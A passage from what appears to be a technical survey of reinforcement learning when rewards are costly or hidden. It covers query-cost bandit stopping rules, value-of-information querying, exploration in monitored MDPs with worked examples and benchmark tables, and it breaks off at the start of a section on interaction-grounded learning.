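Two looks could change the agent's choice. The agent has a ⅓ chance of seeing two 1s in a row, which would raise its estimate to 0.75. If there are 1,000 rounds, switching arms would then gain 0.05 in each of the remaining 998, or about 50 altogether. If c = 2 and the agent takes the second look only when the first shows a 1, the expected gain is about 16.6 and the expected loss, including query costs, is about 3.2.

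Optimism, which assumes the best about unseen rewards, doesn't tell the agent when to query either. The agent plans as if it already knew the rewards, which is also why posterior sampling alone never led the sorting robot to weigh a ball. Schulze and Evans describe a similar failure in Q-learning with random exploration, which learns never to query because querying lowers the value of every action by c.

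In a bandit, the agent should make all its queries at the start, so it only has to decide when to stop querying. If it doesn't query in one round, it learns nothing, and it enters the next round with the same evidence and one round fewer in which to use an answer. A query that wasn't worthwhile in the earlier round therefore can't be worthwhile in the next.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a stopping rule that compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with what the agent might lose by not changing it. The rule first estimates how many looks in a row it would take for another arm to catch up with the current favourite:

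m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1)Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉}.

Here Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has observed arm i, Δ̂ᵢ is the estimated gap between that arm and the favourite, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The arm with the smallest value sets the estimate. If the agent has observed that arm 9 times and the gap is 0.2, then m̂ = 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8.

The agent looks only if

cm̂ < α × (expected regret from committing to the favourite now),

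where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If c = 2, the right-hand side has to exceed 16. Suppose 1,000 rounds remain and the agent expects to lose an average of 0.03 per round by committing, for a total of 30. With α = 1 it looks again. With α = 0.5 the right-hand side is only 15, so it commits. It also commits if α = 1 but only 400 rounds remain, because the expected regret is then 12.

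The more evidence the agent has, the more looks it needs to change its conclusion. After 99 observations with the same gap, m̂ is 800, so at c = 2 another look is justified only if the expected regret exceeds 1,600.

Krueger and colleagues tested the mind-changing rule over 10,000 rounds with query costs of c = 2 and c = 50. They compared it with a method that estimates the value of several looks at once and with two methods that ignore the query cost. One of those two methods looks at the reward with probability 1/t in round t, which averages about ten looks per run. The mind-changing rule never quite beat the best of the others, but it performed more consistently across the two query costs. In another test, with six arms and c = 2, it had slightly lower regret than a rule that stops looking after a fixed number of rounds. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than the fixed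 rule was to its stopping time.

### Stopping when a mistake would be cheap

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, give stopping rules with guarantees. Because confusing two nearly equal arms loses little, the agent should stop looking below a certain gap and accept the risk. Their *worth-it-width* is

w = ∛(8c ln(2Kn/δ)/n),

where δ is the allowed probability that the agent's error bounds fail. The agent commits once it is confident that it would lose no more than w per round. With two arms, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, w is about 0.22 for 10,000 rounds and 0.05 for a million. The longer the agent will use the answer, the smaller the differences it should try to detect.

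A simpler method fixes the number of looks in advance. If an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of at most A√m after m rounds, the agent runs it with

m = (An/(2c))^(2/3)

looks and then continues without looking. This is the earlier calculation with a constant added, and it achieves the n^(2/3) rate. But the constant matters. With n = 10,000 and c = 1, the agent makes about 290 looks if A = 1 and about 1,360 if A = 10, even when one arm is obviously better.

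Their third rule, which can adapt to the evidence, is that the agent looks if doing so would reduce an upper bound on its future regret by at least c. Suppose the bound is 1/√m per round after m looks, 5,000 rounds remain, and c = 1. The 101st look reduces the total bound by about 2.5, so it is worthwhile. The 401st reduces it by only about 0.3, so it is not. This rule also considers one look at a time, but it avoids the problem in the earlier example because the bound shrinks even when the arm the agent ranks highest stays the same.

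In tests with two arms and c = 1, neither this rule nor the mind-changing rule was always better. The mind-changing rule committed earlier but was much more likely to choose the wrong arm. A wrong choice mattered little when the arms were similar or the run was short, and more when the gap between the arms was large or the run was long.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a query rule to posterior sampling. The agent considers requesting a comparison only when its top two actions have similar expected rewards. Similar estimates alone don't justify a query, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions loses little reward. The agent also needs to know how uncertain its estimates are. The method accounts for the query cost and the rater's reliability, but its results are preliminary and it has no regret guarantee yet.

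The argument for putting all queries at the start fails when the agent sees a new context each round, because a later context may be more informative than an earlier one. Tucker and colleagues tested their adaptive rule on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose one of 20 articles for each visitor. Over 1,000 rounds, with query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, the rule did as well as a linear model that was trained on all the data and charged no query costs. The fixed-number method used more labels than necessary.

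Tucker and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat a worst-case regret of order c^(1/3)n^(2/3), which they describe as the first lower bound for the setting. However, *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) credits a lower bound for a closely related problem to *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014). In that problem, the agent can pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms it didn't pull, so allowing these extra observations doesn't remove the n^(2/3) rate.

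### Which states are worth a query

In an MDP, the agent also has to decide where to look. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing the reward for action a in state s as

VOI(s, a) = E[V(π_inf) − V(π_ign)].

V is the expected return over an episode. The policy π_ign is the best one given the agent's current beliefs, and π_inf is the best one if the agent also knows this reward. The average is over the environments the agent considers possible. The agent then queries the reward up to

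N(s, a) = k × E × VOI(s, a)/c

times, where E here is the number of episodes left and k controls how willing the agent is to query.

Suppose a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows that going left gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives an average reward of either 0 or 0.8, with equal probability. Without more information, it goes left and receives 0.5. If it knew the average reward on the right, it would receive 0.8 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.65. The information is therefore worth 0.15 per episode. With 100 episodes left, c = 5 and k = 1, the agent should query the reward on the right up to three times.

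The corridor, like the opening position in chess, is unavoidable, so the formula gives N = 0 there, however uncertain its rewards are.

However, an agent that follows the formula can spend too much on queries. In the example, three queries cost 15, which is exactly what perfect knowledge would be worth over 100 episodes, but a few noisy observations are worth less. The formula also leaves out the reward the agent gives up to reach the state it wants to query.

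Krueger and colleagues compared this approach with one that queries every state and action the same number of times. The second approach picks that number by simulating different choices in environments drawn from the agent's beliefs, and it can revise its choice before each episode. Both used posterior sampling to choose actions, and the agents knew how their actions changed the state. The tests ran for 4,096 episodes with c = 1 and c = 10.

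In the *long-Y* environment, a long path ends in a fork, and only the last two states are worth querying. The value-of-information methods did better there because they didn't query the unavoidable states. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, choosing the number of queries by simulation worked better, and the results on a 4 × 4 grid were similar. The value-of-information methods collected more reward in the chain, but their query costs were so high that they did worse overall. They also made too few of their queries in the early episodes, when the answers would have been useful for the longest time.

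In the chain with c = 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the task was difficult and the agent's prior was optimistic. They describe their experiments as limited, so the results are better evidence for treating states differently than for any particular formula.

### Simulating the consequences of a look

Schulze and Evans treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. The agent's beliefs after a query can depend on the answer, while a blank leaves its beliefs about the reward unchanged. The agent plans by *Monte-Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of each choice by simulating many possible futures. With enough simulations, the search finds the best policy for the agent's prior. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, this agent doesn't have to know the transitions in advance. The method still assumes immediate answers,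 queries about the current action and a fixed query cost.

An existing version of this search, BAMCP, hardly ever looked at the reward. A look is valuable only if the agent uses what it learns, and the simple policy that completed each simulated future ignored that information. Looking therefore seemed worthless, so the agent didn't look, which left the simple policy with no real rewards to learn from. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, trains that policy during each simulation and averages several simulated futures before it judges a choice.

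They tested both versions on two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, with each look subtracting c = 0.5 from the return and runs of up to 40 rounds. In runs of more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the return of an agent that looked three times and always pulled the better arm. That agent would average 30.5 over 40 rounds, compared with 20 for random choices. The original version did little better than random. Short runs were difficult even for BAMCP++. With 15 rounds, it still wrongly chose not to look after 100,000 simulations, because looking increases the return only if the agent then makes almost no mistakes.

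The next table gives average returns, after query costs, in some of the larger tests. "First N" means the agent queries the reward the first N times it takes each action in each state. In the late fork, only the last choice matters, while in the early fork the agent chooses at the start and all the later rewards matter.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing rule | First N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
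| Late fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

The early fork in the last row has ten states, and the agent has to plan over 250 steps. BAMCP++ used the same number of simulations there as in the smaller tasks, which was too few to find good plans. The choice of tasks favored First N, because all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of N suited them all. The mind-changing rule needed separate tuning for each kind of task.

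### Asking about other steps

An agent can ask about states it isn't in if its description of a state captures everything that matters. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent waits until the end of each episode and then asks people about the actions it is least certain of. People no longer have to answer immediately, and the agent can ask about steps other than the current one.

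The most uncertain reward isn't always the most useful one to ask about. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has only four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, so it makes two queries instead of four.

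The method uses posterior sampling to produce candidate policies. It draws several reward functions from the agent's beliefs and finds a good policy for each. A separate rule chooses the query by picking the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then selecting the question expected to reveal most about that difference. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the rewards are independent, with a variance of 1 for the apple, 1 for the corn and 9 for the cherry. The difference in return between the routes has a variance of 2. An exact answer about the apple would reduce this to 1, while an answer about the cherry would leave it at 2.

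Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, a swimming robot had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random queries and 13.3 for queries chosen to reveal as much as possible about the reward function. When the method chose its candidate policies only once, at the beginning, instead of updating them, the regret was 7.6.

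The method was also used to train neural networks on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons between video-like clips of behaviour. On average it learned faster than the alternatives, but in a few tasks it did worse than random queries. It took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. It tries to find a good policy with as few queries as possible, rather than weighing a query cost against reward, and it assumes that practice in the environment is easy to obtain. All the answers came from a simulated expert.

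A simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also suggests that collecting the most information isn't always the best strategy. Random queries needed 958 comparisons to reduce errors in predicted preferences to 10%, while choosing the most informative queries took 563 and a method called boundary lookahead took 413. But as the number of features in the reward increased, choosing the most informative queries eventually took more comparisons than choosing at random.

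People may also need help to answer well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, direct queries at features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tell the person which features to consider. In simulation, targeting the queries improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, targeting the queries and telling people which features to consider both helped the robot recover the reward, and they worked better together.

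### When queries have different prices

A blood test and a scan don't cost the same, so a fixed price c is often unrealistic. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) studies an agent that can buy tests one at a time, each with its own price, before making a decision about a person. The agent knows how the reward depends on the test results and the decision, but if it skips some tests, it can't calculate the reward it earned. It should stop testing when the expected improvement in its decision no longer justifies the price of another test.

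*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to choose among several language models when some models' answers cost more to evaluate than others' and the total evaluation budget is limited. The agent evaluates the models with higher evaluation costs less often. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 400, it evaluates a model with a cost of 1 after every 25 uses and a model with a cost of 4 after every 100, so total spending stays within the budget whichever models it uses. The limited feedback multiplies the regret bound by √(10,000/400) = 5.

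These schedules don't show how much regret each price adds. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) notes that it is difficult to prove a bound that depends on each action's cost.

### Choosing labels for existing data

Sometimes the agent already has records of behaviour but can get reward labels for only some of the states in them. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose those states. This setting drops all three of the original assumptions. The labels don't have to be immediate, the agent doesn't have to visit a state to get its label, and a limit on the number of labels replaces the query cost.

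The table compares three simple strategies for choosing which states to label, giving their average returns in four small tasks with 30% of the states labelled. It also gives the return from the best possible choice of labels. *Visitation* sampling favours states that appear often in the data, and *uniform* sampling gives every state the same chance. *Guided* sampling starts like visitation sampling but increasingly favours states that lead to the most valuable state found so far.

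| Task | Guided | Visitation | Uniform | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| Cliff walk | −370 | −463 | −1,275 | −84 |
| Two rooms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In every task except the cliff walk, the best choice of 30% gave the same return as the best choice of 90%. The simple strategies gave much lower returns. Uniform sampling was the worst in three tasks but the best in the two-room task, where the agent has to pass through a doorway that rarely appears in the data. In the cliff walk, visitation sampling improved to −93 when it used the states visited by the latest policy instead of those in the original records.

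Trying every combination of labels to find the best one is impractical, because there are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 of 50 states to label. Chaudhari and colleagues found that adding one label at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the policy, was nearly as good and needed at most 1,250 trials. But in each trial, someone must measure how well the resulting policy performs under the true reward, which may take as much effort as providing the labels.

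The best labels tended to be on high-reward paths, on nearby states from which the agent could return to those paths, and on states with penalties. These patterns partly reflect the method's choice to replace each missing reward with zero or the lowest possible reward. Labelling a penalty is especially useful when the method fills in zero, because an unlabelled penalty then looks harmless. An agent that assumed the worst about missing rewards would need that label less.

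*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a different method to fill in missing labels when training a language model. It requests correct answers for some prompts and combines the model's own responses into substitute labels for the rest. The limit on requests applies to all of training, so the designer can make more requests in some rounds than in others. With 100 prompts in each of 200 rounds and a limit of 10%, that allows 2,000 requests in total. Requests are most useful where the model's responses agree on a wrong answer, because the substitute label would reward the mistake.

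## Exploring so that hidden rewards come into view

In most of the previous section's methods, the agent sees a reward as soon as it asks for one. In many monitored MDPs, however, it first has to walk to a button, fetch a device or wait for the right person. The agent therefore has to plan how to see rewards as well as how to earn them, but standard exploration strategies only address how to earn them.

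### Why an optimistic agent keeps taking the near coin

Suppose the corridor with two coins has six cells, and the agent starts in the second from the left. The coin in the leftmost cell is worth 0.1 and the coin in the rightmost cell is worth 1. The episode ends when the agent reaches either coin. At the start, the agent can push a button, which takes one step and gives a reward of −0.2. The agent can then see what the coins are worth until the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

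An optimistic agent assumes that any reward it hasn't seen is as high as possible, here 1, and follows the plan with the highest estimated return.

| Plan | Optimistic estimate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Take the near coin | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Take the far coin | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push the button, then take the near coin | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Push the button, then take the far coin | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The agent takes the near coin. If it could see the reward, its estimate for that plan would drop to 0.1, and it would try the far coin next and stay with it. But it sees a blank instead, so the table doesn't change, and it takes the near coin again in every later episode, losing 0.63 each time.

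A reward model doesn't help, because it has no data about either coin and can only return the value it started with. Parisi and colleagues call this a vicious cycle, because the agent needs an accurate reward model to explore well but has to explore well to get one.

Occasional random actions would solve the agent's problem in this small corridor, since one accidental push of the button would reveal that the near coin is worth only 0.1. They help much less when the agent needs a long sequence of actions to see a reward.

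### Posterior sampling in the corridor

Now suppose the agent knows that one coin is worth 1 and the other 0.1, and considers both arrangements equally likely. Under either arrangement, the best plan is to walk straight to the valuable coin, so an agent using posterior sampling never pushes the button, for the same reason that the sorting robot never weighed a ball. It therefore takes the near coin in half its episodes, for an average return of 0.41. Pushing the button once and walking to the far coin would show the agent which coin is valuable, and would lose only 0.27 compared with going there directly.

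The problem is specific to hidden rewards. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for posterior sampling in tasks where every visit to a state produces a fresh reward and next state. Parisi and colleagues note that methods with a bonus for information can choose suboptimal actions such as pushing the button, but often require calculations that are intractable even in small tasks.

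Optimism can also work when the agent cannot always see the state. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study tasks where the probability of seeing the state depends on the agent's action. The regret of their optimistic algorithm grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the same rate as when the state is always visible. Optimism probably works better here than with hidden rewards because even an agent that already knows how the task works can use the state to choose its next action. The best policy may therefore include actions that reveal the state, while seeing the reward would not help such an agent.

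### Exploring by visit counts

Parisi and colleagues take the reward out of exploration altogether. Their method, *Directed Exploration-Exploitation*, counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. The counts cover the environment and the monitor together, so walking right with the monitor on and walking right with it off have separate entries. At each step, the agent does the following:

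1. It picks the state and action it has visited least as its goal, and breaks ties in a fixed order.
2. It calculates β = log t / N, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of visits to the goal.
3. If β is above a threshold, it moves towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q entry.

The fixed order stops the agent from switching between equally rare goals before it reaches one. The experiments used a threshold of 0.01, so after 10,000 steps, when log t is 9.2, the agent follows its Q table only if it has visited every entry about 920 times. After a million steps, it needs about 1,380 visits to each entry. The required number of visits grows so slowly that the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

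In the corridor, pushing the button and taking the far coin with the monitor on are entries like any others, so the agent will eventually do both, even if they look like poor choices.

The agent learns a *successor function* for each goal so that it can reach the goal quickly. This function estimates how often the agent will visit the goal from a given starting point, with later visits discounted. The agent learns it by Q-learning, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. This substitute reward is never hidden, because the agent always knows its own location. If γ = 0.9 and we count only the first visit, a goal three steps away has a value of 0.73 and one five steps away has a value of 0.59, so the agent prefers the shorter route.

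When moves can fail, the agent may not take the route that is fastest on average, because the discount factor makes very long delays count for almost nothing. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 step half the time and 100 steps otherwise. The first has a value of about 0.35 and the second about 0.45, so the agent picks the second, even though it takes 50.5 steps on average.

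Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy. Let K be the number of entries, D a limit on the average time to reach any goal from anywhere, and β̄ the threshold. The expected share of the first t steps that the agent spends exploring is then less than

(KD/t) × (log t/β̄ + 1).

With K = 24, D = 50 and β̄ = 0.01, this is about 19% after 10 million steps and 0.25% after a billion. The proof also assumes, as before, that every reward is visible in some situation and that the monitor is truthful. A finite D rules out traps, which matters because the agent explores by seeking out the least-visited action. If the houseplant robot had never smashed the pot, smashing it would be its next goal.

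### What the coin experiments measured

Parisi and colleagues tested the method on eight small tasks, most of them grids with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1. They combined each task with six monitors. The easiest showed every reward, and another hid half the nonzero rewards at random. The other four gave the agent some control over whether it saw rewards. Depending on the monitor, it could ask to see the reward at a penalty of 0.2, switch monitoring on with a button, consult one of four experts who were available at random, or carry out a series of monitor actions in the right order, starting over after any mistake.

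The experiments compared directed exploration with pure optimism, random exploration and three strategies that give bonuses for rare actions. All used a reward model to estimate the rewards the agent couldn't see. Pure optimism was best when every reward was visible and nothing was random, but it settled on poor policies once half the nonzero rewards were hidden. Across 100 runs per task, only directed exploration learned an optimal policy in the great majority of runs with every monitor. It had a clear lead on every task except *River Swim*, where the agent moves between six cells against a current that often pushes it back. On that task, directed exploration did no worse than the others but not significantly better.

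These results describe the learned policy, which the researchers tested separately from exploration, so they don't include what the agent lost while exploring. In a 6 × 6 grid where the agent could ask for rewards, it saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, and so incurred roughly 1,500 in penalties to find a coin worth 1. In every experiment, β stayed above the threshold, so the agent never began to exploit what it had learned. With the four experts, the same grid has 2,880 entries, and even perfectly uniform exploration would take about 4.4 million steps to reach the threshold, while the runs lasted 50,000. The method therefore suits training in a simulator, where penalties don't matter much, better than tasks where they count towards regret.

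In theory, ignoring the reward during exploration also increases the number of episodes needed. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) defines *reward-free exploration* as a setting in which the learner sees no rewards while it explores and receives the true reward function afterwards. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bound of order S²AH³/ε² episodes for this problem, compared with SAH³/ε² for ordinary learning, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the allowed shortfall in return. With 100 states, the first bound is 100 times the second. If the reward function belongs to a fixed list of M candidates, a result by Ridel and Cohen reduces the main term to SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors that depend partly on M.

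An agent in a monitored MDP has a harder task in one respect, because it isn't given the reward function at the end. It has to observe the rewards itself, so it should make more visits to places where it can see them than to places where it can't.

### When some rewards never appear

Directed exploration relies on every reward being visible somewhere. Kazemipour and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because sensors may cover only part of a building, and a human supervisor may never be available in the evening.

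They call two monitored MDPs indistinguishable if they differ only in their environment rewards and every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both. A monitored MDP is *solvable* if it is indistinguishable only from itself, which means the agent can eventually learn every reward. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*. The houseplant task is therefore unsolvable if the robot can never see the reward for waiting beside a dry plant, even if the owner promises that this reward is too small to matter. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a wider definition, which counts a task as solvable if one policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent can't tell apart. The houseplant task is solvable under this definition, which is the same test as in the section on partial monitoring.

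In an unsolvable task, Kazemipour and colleagues want the agent to learn a *minimax-optimal policy*, which is the best policy if every reward the agent can never observe takes its lowest possible value.

In the earlier example, the agent could take some gold bars or go left to either a snake or a treasure, without ever seeing which. Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1. The minimax-optimal policy is to take the gold, because the worst case is a snake on the left. If the treasure is there instead, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could have each time, without finding out.

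Lowering a reward never raises a policy's return. So if the hidden rewards can vary independently, every policy has the same worst case, in which each hidden reward is at its minimum. The agent can therefore plan for that one pessimistic task instead of comparing every possible task.

### Three changes to an optimistic algorithm

The agent doesn't know in advance which rewards it can never see. If it becomes pessimistic too early, it will miss rewards that are merely hard to observe, but if it stays optimistic, it will keep looking forever for rewards it can't see. Kazemipour and colleagues address both problems with an algorithm called *Monitored MBIE-EB*.

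It builds on MBIE-EB, an optimistic method for ordinary MDPs. MBIE-EB estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities from experience, then adds a bonus of β/√N to the reward of an action the agent has taken N times. (This β is a constant, unrelated to the ratio above.) The agent plans as if the bonus were real reward, so it seeks out actions it has rarely tried.

The first change gives each unknown its own bonus:

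planned reward = R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N.

R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards. Nᵉ counts only the times the agent has seen the environment reward, Nᵐ counts uses of the monitor action in that monitor state, and N counts the full combination of states and actions. Suppose the houseplant robot has seen the reward for watering a dry plant 25 times and has called the owner 100 times, but has done both at once only 4 times. If each β is 1, the three bonuses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. The robot doesn't have to relearn the reward for watering for each way of using the monitor.

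The second change is that when Nᵉ = 0, the algorithm replaces the estimated environment reward and its bonus with the lowest possible reward. This keeps the agent away from rewards it can never see, but also discourages it from looking for rewards it could see with more effort.

The third change adds separate episodes for finding rewards. In an *observe* episode, the agent ignores the task and plans to see rewards it has never seen. In an *optimize* episode, it follows the pessimistic plan. Once the agent has seen a reward, it gets no credit for seeing it again in later observe episodes, apart from a small bonus for trying rare combinations.

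### How long to keep trying after a blank

During observe episodes, the agent needs to know how much hope is left for an action that has so far shown only blanks. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the chance that the action reveals the reward. If this chance is μ, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The agent keeps every value of μ for which that probability is at least e^(−b), where b sets how confident it wants to be. The largest such value is

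1 − exp(−b/n).

With b = 5, the agent rules out a value of μ once the failures it has seen would have had less than a 0.7% chance if that value were correct.

| Failures in a row, n | Upper bound on the chance of seeing the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |

The bound is the agent's reward for trying the action again. All else being equal, the agent tries an action that has failed 10 times before one that has failed 100 times. At this level of confidence, 100 failures are just enough to rule out a monitor that shows rewards 5% of the time. An agent that gave up after its first failure would miss 95% of the rewards such a monitor could show.

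### The sample bound

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, that number is at most

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. They describe this as the first bound of its kind for monitored MDPs. Earlier results, including the one for directed exploration, covered only what happens in the limit.

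The factor 1/ρ appears because the agent needs a certain number of visible rewards and must act 1/ρ times on average to see each one. If rewards appear 5% of the time, seeing 100 of them takes about 2,000 actions. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that for a bandit that shows each reward with probability ρ, any reliable learner needs a number of pulls at least proportional to 1/ρ.

The formula applies when 1/ρ is larger than the number of joint states, |S|. When 1/ρ is smaller, the proof replaces it with |S|, because the agent then needs more time to learn the transitions than the rewards. With 100 joint states, the guarantee is therefore about the same whether rewards appear every time or 5% of the time.

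A reward that the agent can see only once in a million tries makes the bound very large, while a reward it can never see doesn't affect ρ. This is because the agent has to find and act on any reward it can see, but only has to do well under the worst assumption about a reward it can't.

### Tests in the Bottleneck

Kazemipour and colleagues designed a grid called *Bottleneck* to test both kinds of hidden reward. The treasure is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. Several other cells also have a reward of −10, which the agent can never see. A button turns on a monitor that shows the remaining rewards but subtracts 0.2 at every step. In one version the monitor always shows rewards when it is on, and in the other it shows them only 5% of the time.

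Monitored MBIE-EB learned the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, though much more slowly at 5%. It went to the treasure, avoided the snake and the hidden cells, and switched the monitor off if it was on at the start. Directed exploration kept walking through the hidden cells. Its reward model started with random estimates between −0.1 and 0.1 and never received any data to correct them.

That comparison partly reflects the starting values. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that directed exploration also converges to a minimax-optimal policy if its reward model starts at the lowest possible reward. With that change, it still learned more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB, especially with monitors that had many states and actions, because it is designed to visit every combination of state and action equally often.

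They also removed parts of their algorithm. Without pessimism, the agent did well when every reward was observable, but otherwise it endlessly visited cells whose rewards were hidden. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it did well when the monitor always worked, because a single blank proved that a reward was unobservable. When the monitor worked only 5% of the time, this version gave up on rewards it could have seen.

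Monitored MBIE-EB did better than directed exploration on 43 of 48 benchmarks that combined the earlier tasks and monitors, and about equally well on the other five. As before, the tests scored the learned policy and did not count losses during exploration.

The algorithm can also use a description of the monitor if the designer has one. In the 5% version of Bottleneck, an agent given this description needed about 30% fewer steps to find the minimax-optimal policy. The description covered which rewards the agent could see and how likely it was to see them, so the agent only had to learn the environment.

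### Assuming the worst or acting on a prior

Bottleneck couldn't show how much reward pessimism can lose, because the hidden cells were as bad as the algorithm assumed. If one of them had contained a second treasure, the minimax-optimal policy would have avoided that cell too.

The agent can instead act on a prior. In the snake and treasure example, suppose the agent assigns probability p to the treasure being on the left. Going left then has an expected reward of p − 10(1 − p), which is more than the gold's 0.1 only if p is above about 0.92. An agent that is 80% sure of the treasure would therefore take the gold, as the minimax-optimal policy does, while one that is 95% sure would go left.

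The argument for assuming the worst is that experience can never correct this prior. If the agent is 95% sure and wrong, it meets the snake every time and gets 10.1 less than it would by taking the gold. The minimax-optimal policy guarantees 0.1 whatever is on the left.

However, the guarantee ignores how much the agent might gain. Suppose the treasure is worth 100 and the worst outcome on the left is a harmless −0.5. Going left is then better on average if the chance of treasure is above 0.6%, but the minimax-optimal policy still takes the gold. A designer who has reliable evidence from similar tasks would waste that evidence by using this policy.

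The result also depends on the lowest possible reward, which the designer has to supply. Suppose the only way to the treasure worth 1 passes through one cell with a hidden reward. Ignoring discounting, the worst possible total is −9 if the minimum is −10, so the agent settles for the gold. If the minimum is −0.5, the worst possible total is 0.5, so the agent goes through the cell to the treasure. A designer who sets the minimum very low to be safe may get an agent that avoids every unmonitored area.

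Setting every hidden reward to its minimum can also be too pessimistic when the designer knows how the rewards are related. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, and the agent can observe neither reward. The algorithm assumes both lead to 0 and takes gold worth 0.1, even though choosing a door at random has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever door is the good one. The cautious agents of Mohammedalamen and Bowling, which average over the worst few of several reward models, are a compromise between these approaches. They can account for related rewards if the models have learned the relationship.

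### From the theorem to a working agent

The theorem's settings are impractical. They put all the observe episodes at the start of training, and the number of these episodes is of order |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵). For 25 joint states, 5 joint actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes, ignoring constant factors.

In their experiments, Kazemipour and colleagues instead let the number of observe episodes grow with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a base of 1.005, an agent spends almost all of its first 1,460 episodes observing, and about 18% of its first 10,000. They tuned the bonus sizes by hand for each environment. They started b at 0.05 and let it increase slowly as the agent gained experience. The theorem would set b above 20 for a task with 100 joint state-action pairs if γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. With b = 0.05, the upper bound on the chance of seeing a reward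 falls to 0.049 after one blank, whereas with b = 5 it takes 100 blanks to fall that far. The experiments therefore show that the three changes work together in small grids, but they don't test the guarantee.

Kazemipour and colleagues also regard the split between observe and optimize episodes as inelegant, and would prefer a single plan that balances both aims. They describe deciding when to stop looking for a reward as an optimal stopping problem, like the one in bandits with a query cost. They expect that solving it better would improve both the bound and the results.

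Both algorithms count visits, so they need a list of all joint states and actions. Directed exploration also stores a successor function for each goal. For the grid with four experts, that is 2,880 tables with 2,880 entries each, or about 8.3 million numbers. In the garden with more than 10¹⁸ states, an agent would almost never visit the same state twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Parisi and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with one neural network that takes the goal as an input, and replacing the counts with *pseudocounts*, which estimate how familiar a new state is from its similarity to earlier ones. But pseudocounts would bring back the problem of the cacti. If the network treats a cactus as a familiar plant, the agent will count watering it as already explored and may never look for the reward.

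## Inferring the reward from other signals when it is never shown

The agents in the previous sections see at least some of their rewards as numbers, but other agents never do. For example, a prosthetic arm may get only its user's brain signals, and a smart speaker only its owner's tone of voice. These agents have to work out what the signals mean while they learn how to act.

### Learning a policy and a decoder together

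Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study a version of this problem without states. In each round, the agent sees a context x and picks one of K actions. The environment then produces a hidden reward r, which is 0 or 1, and feedback y, which the agent sees. The feedback might be a gesture, a sound or an image, and nobody tells the agent which kinds are good.

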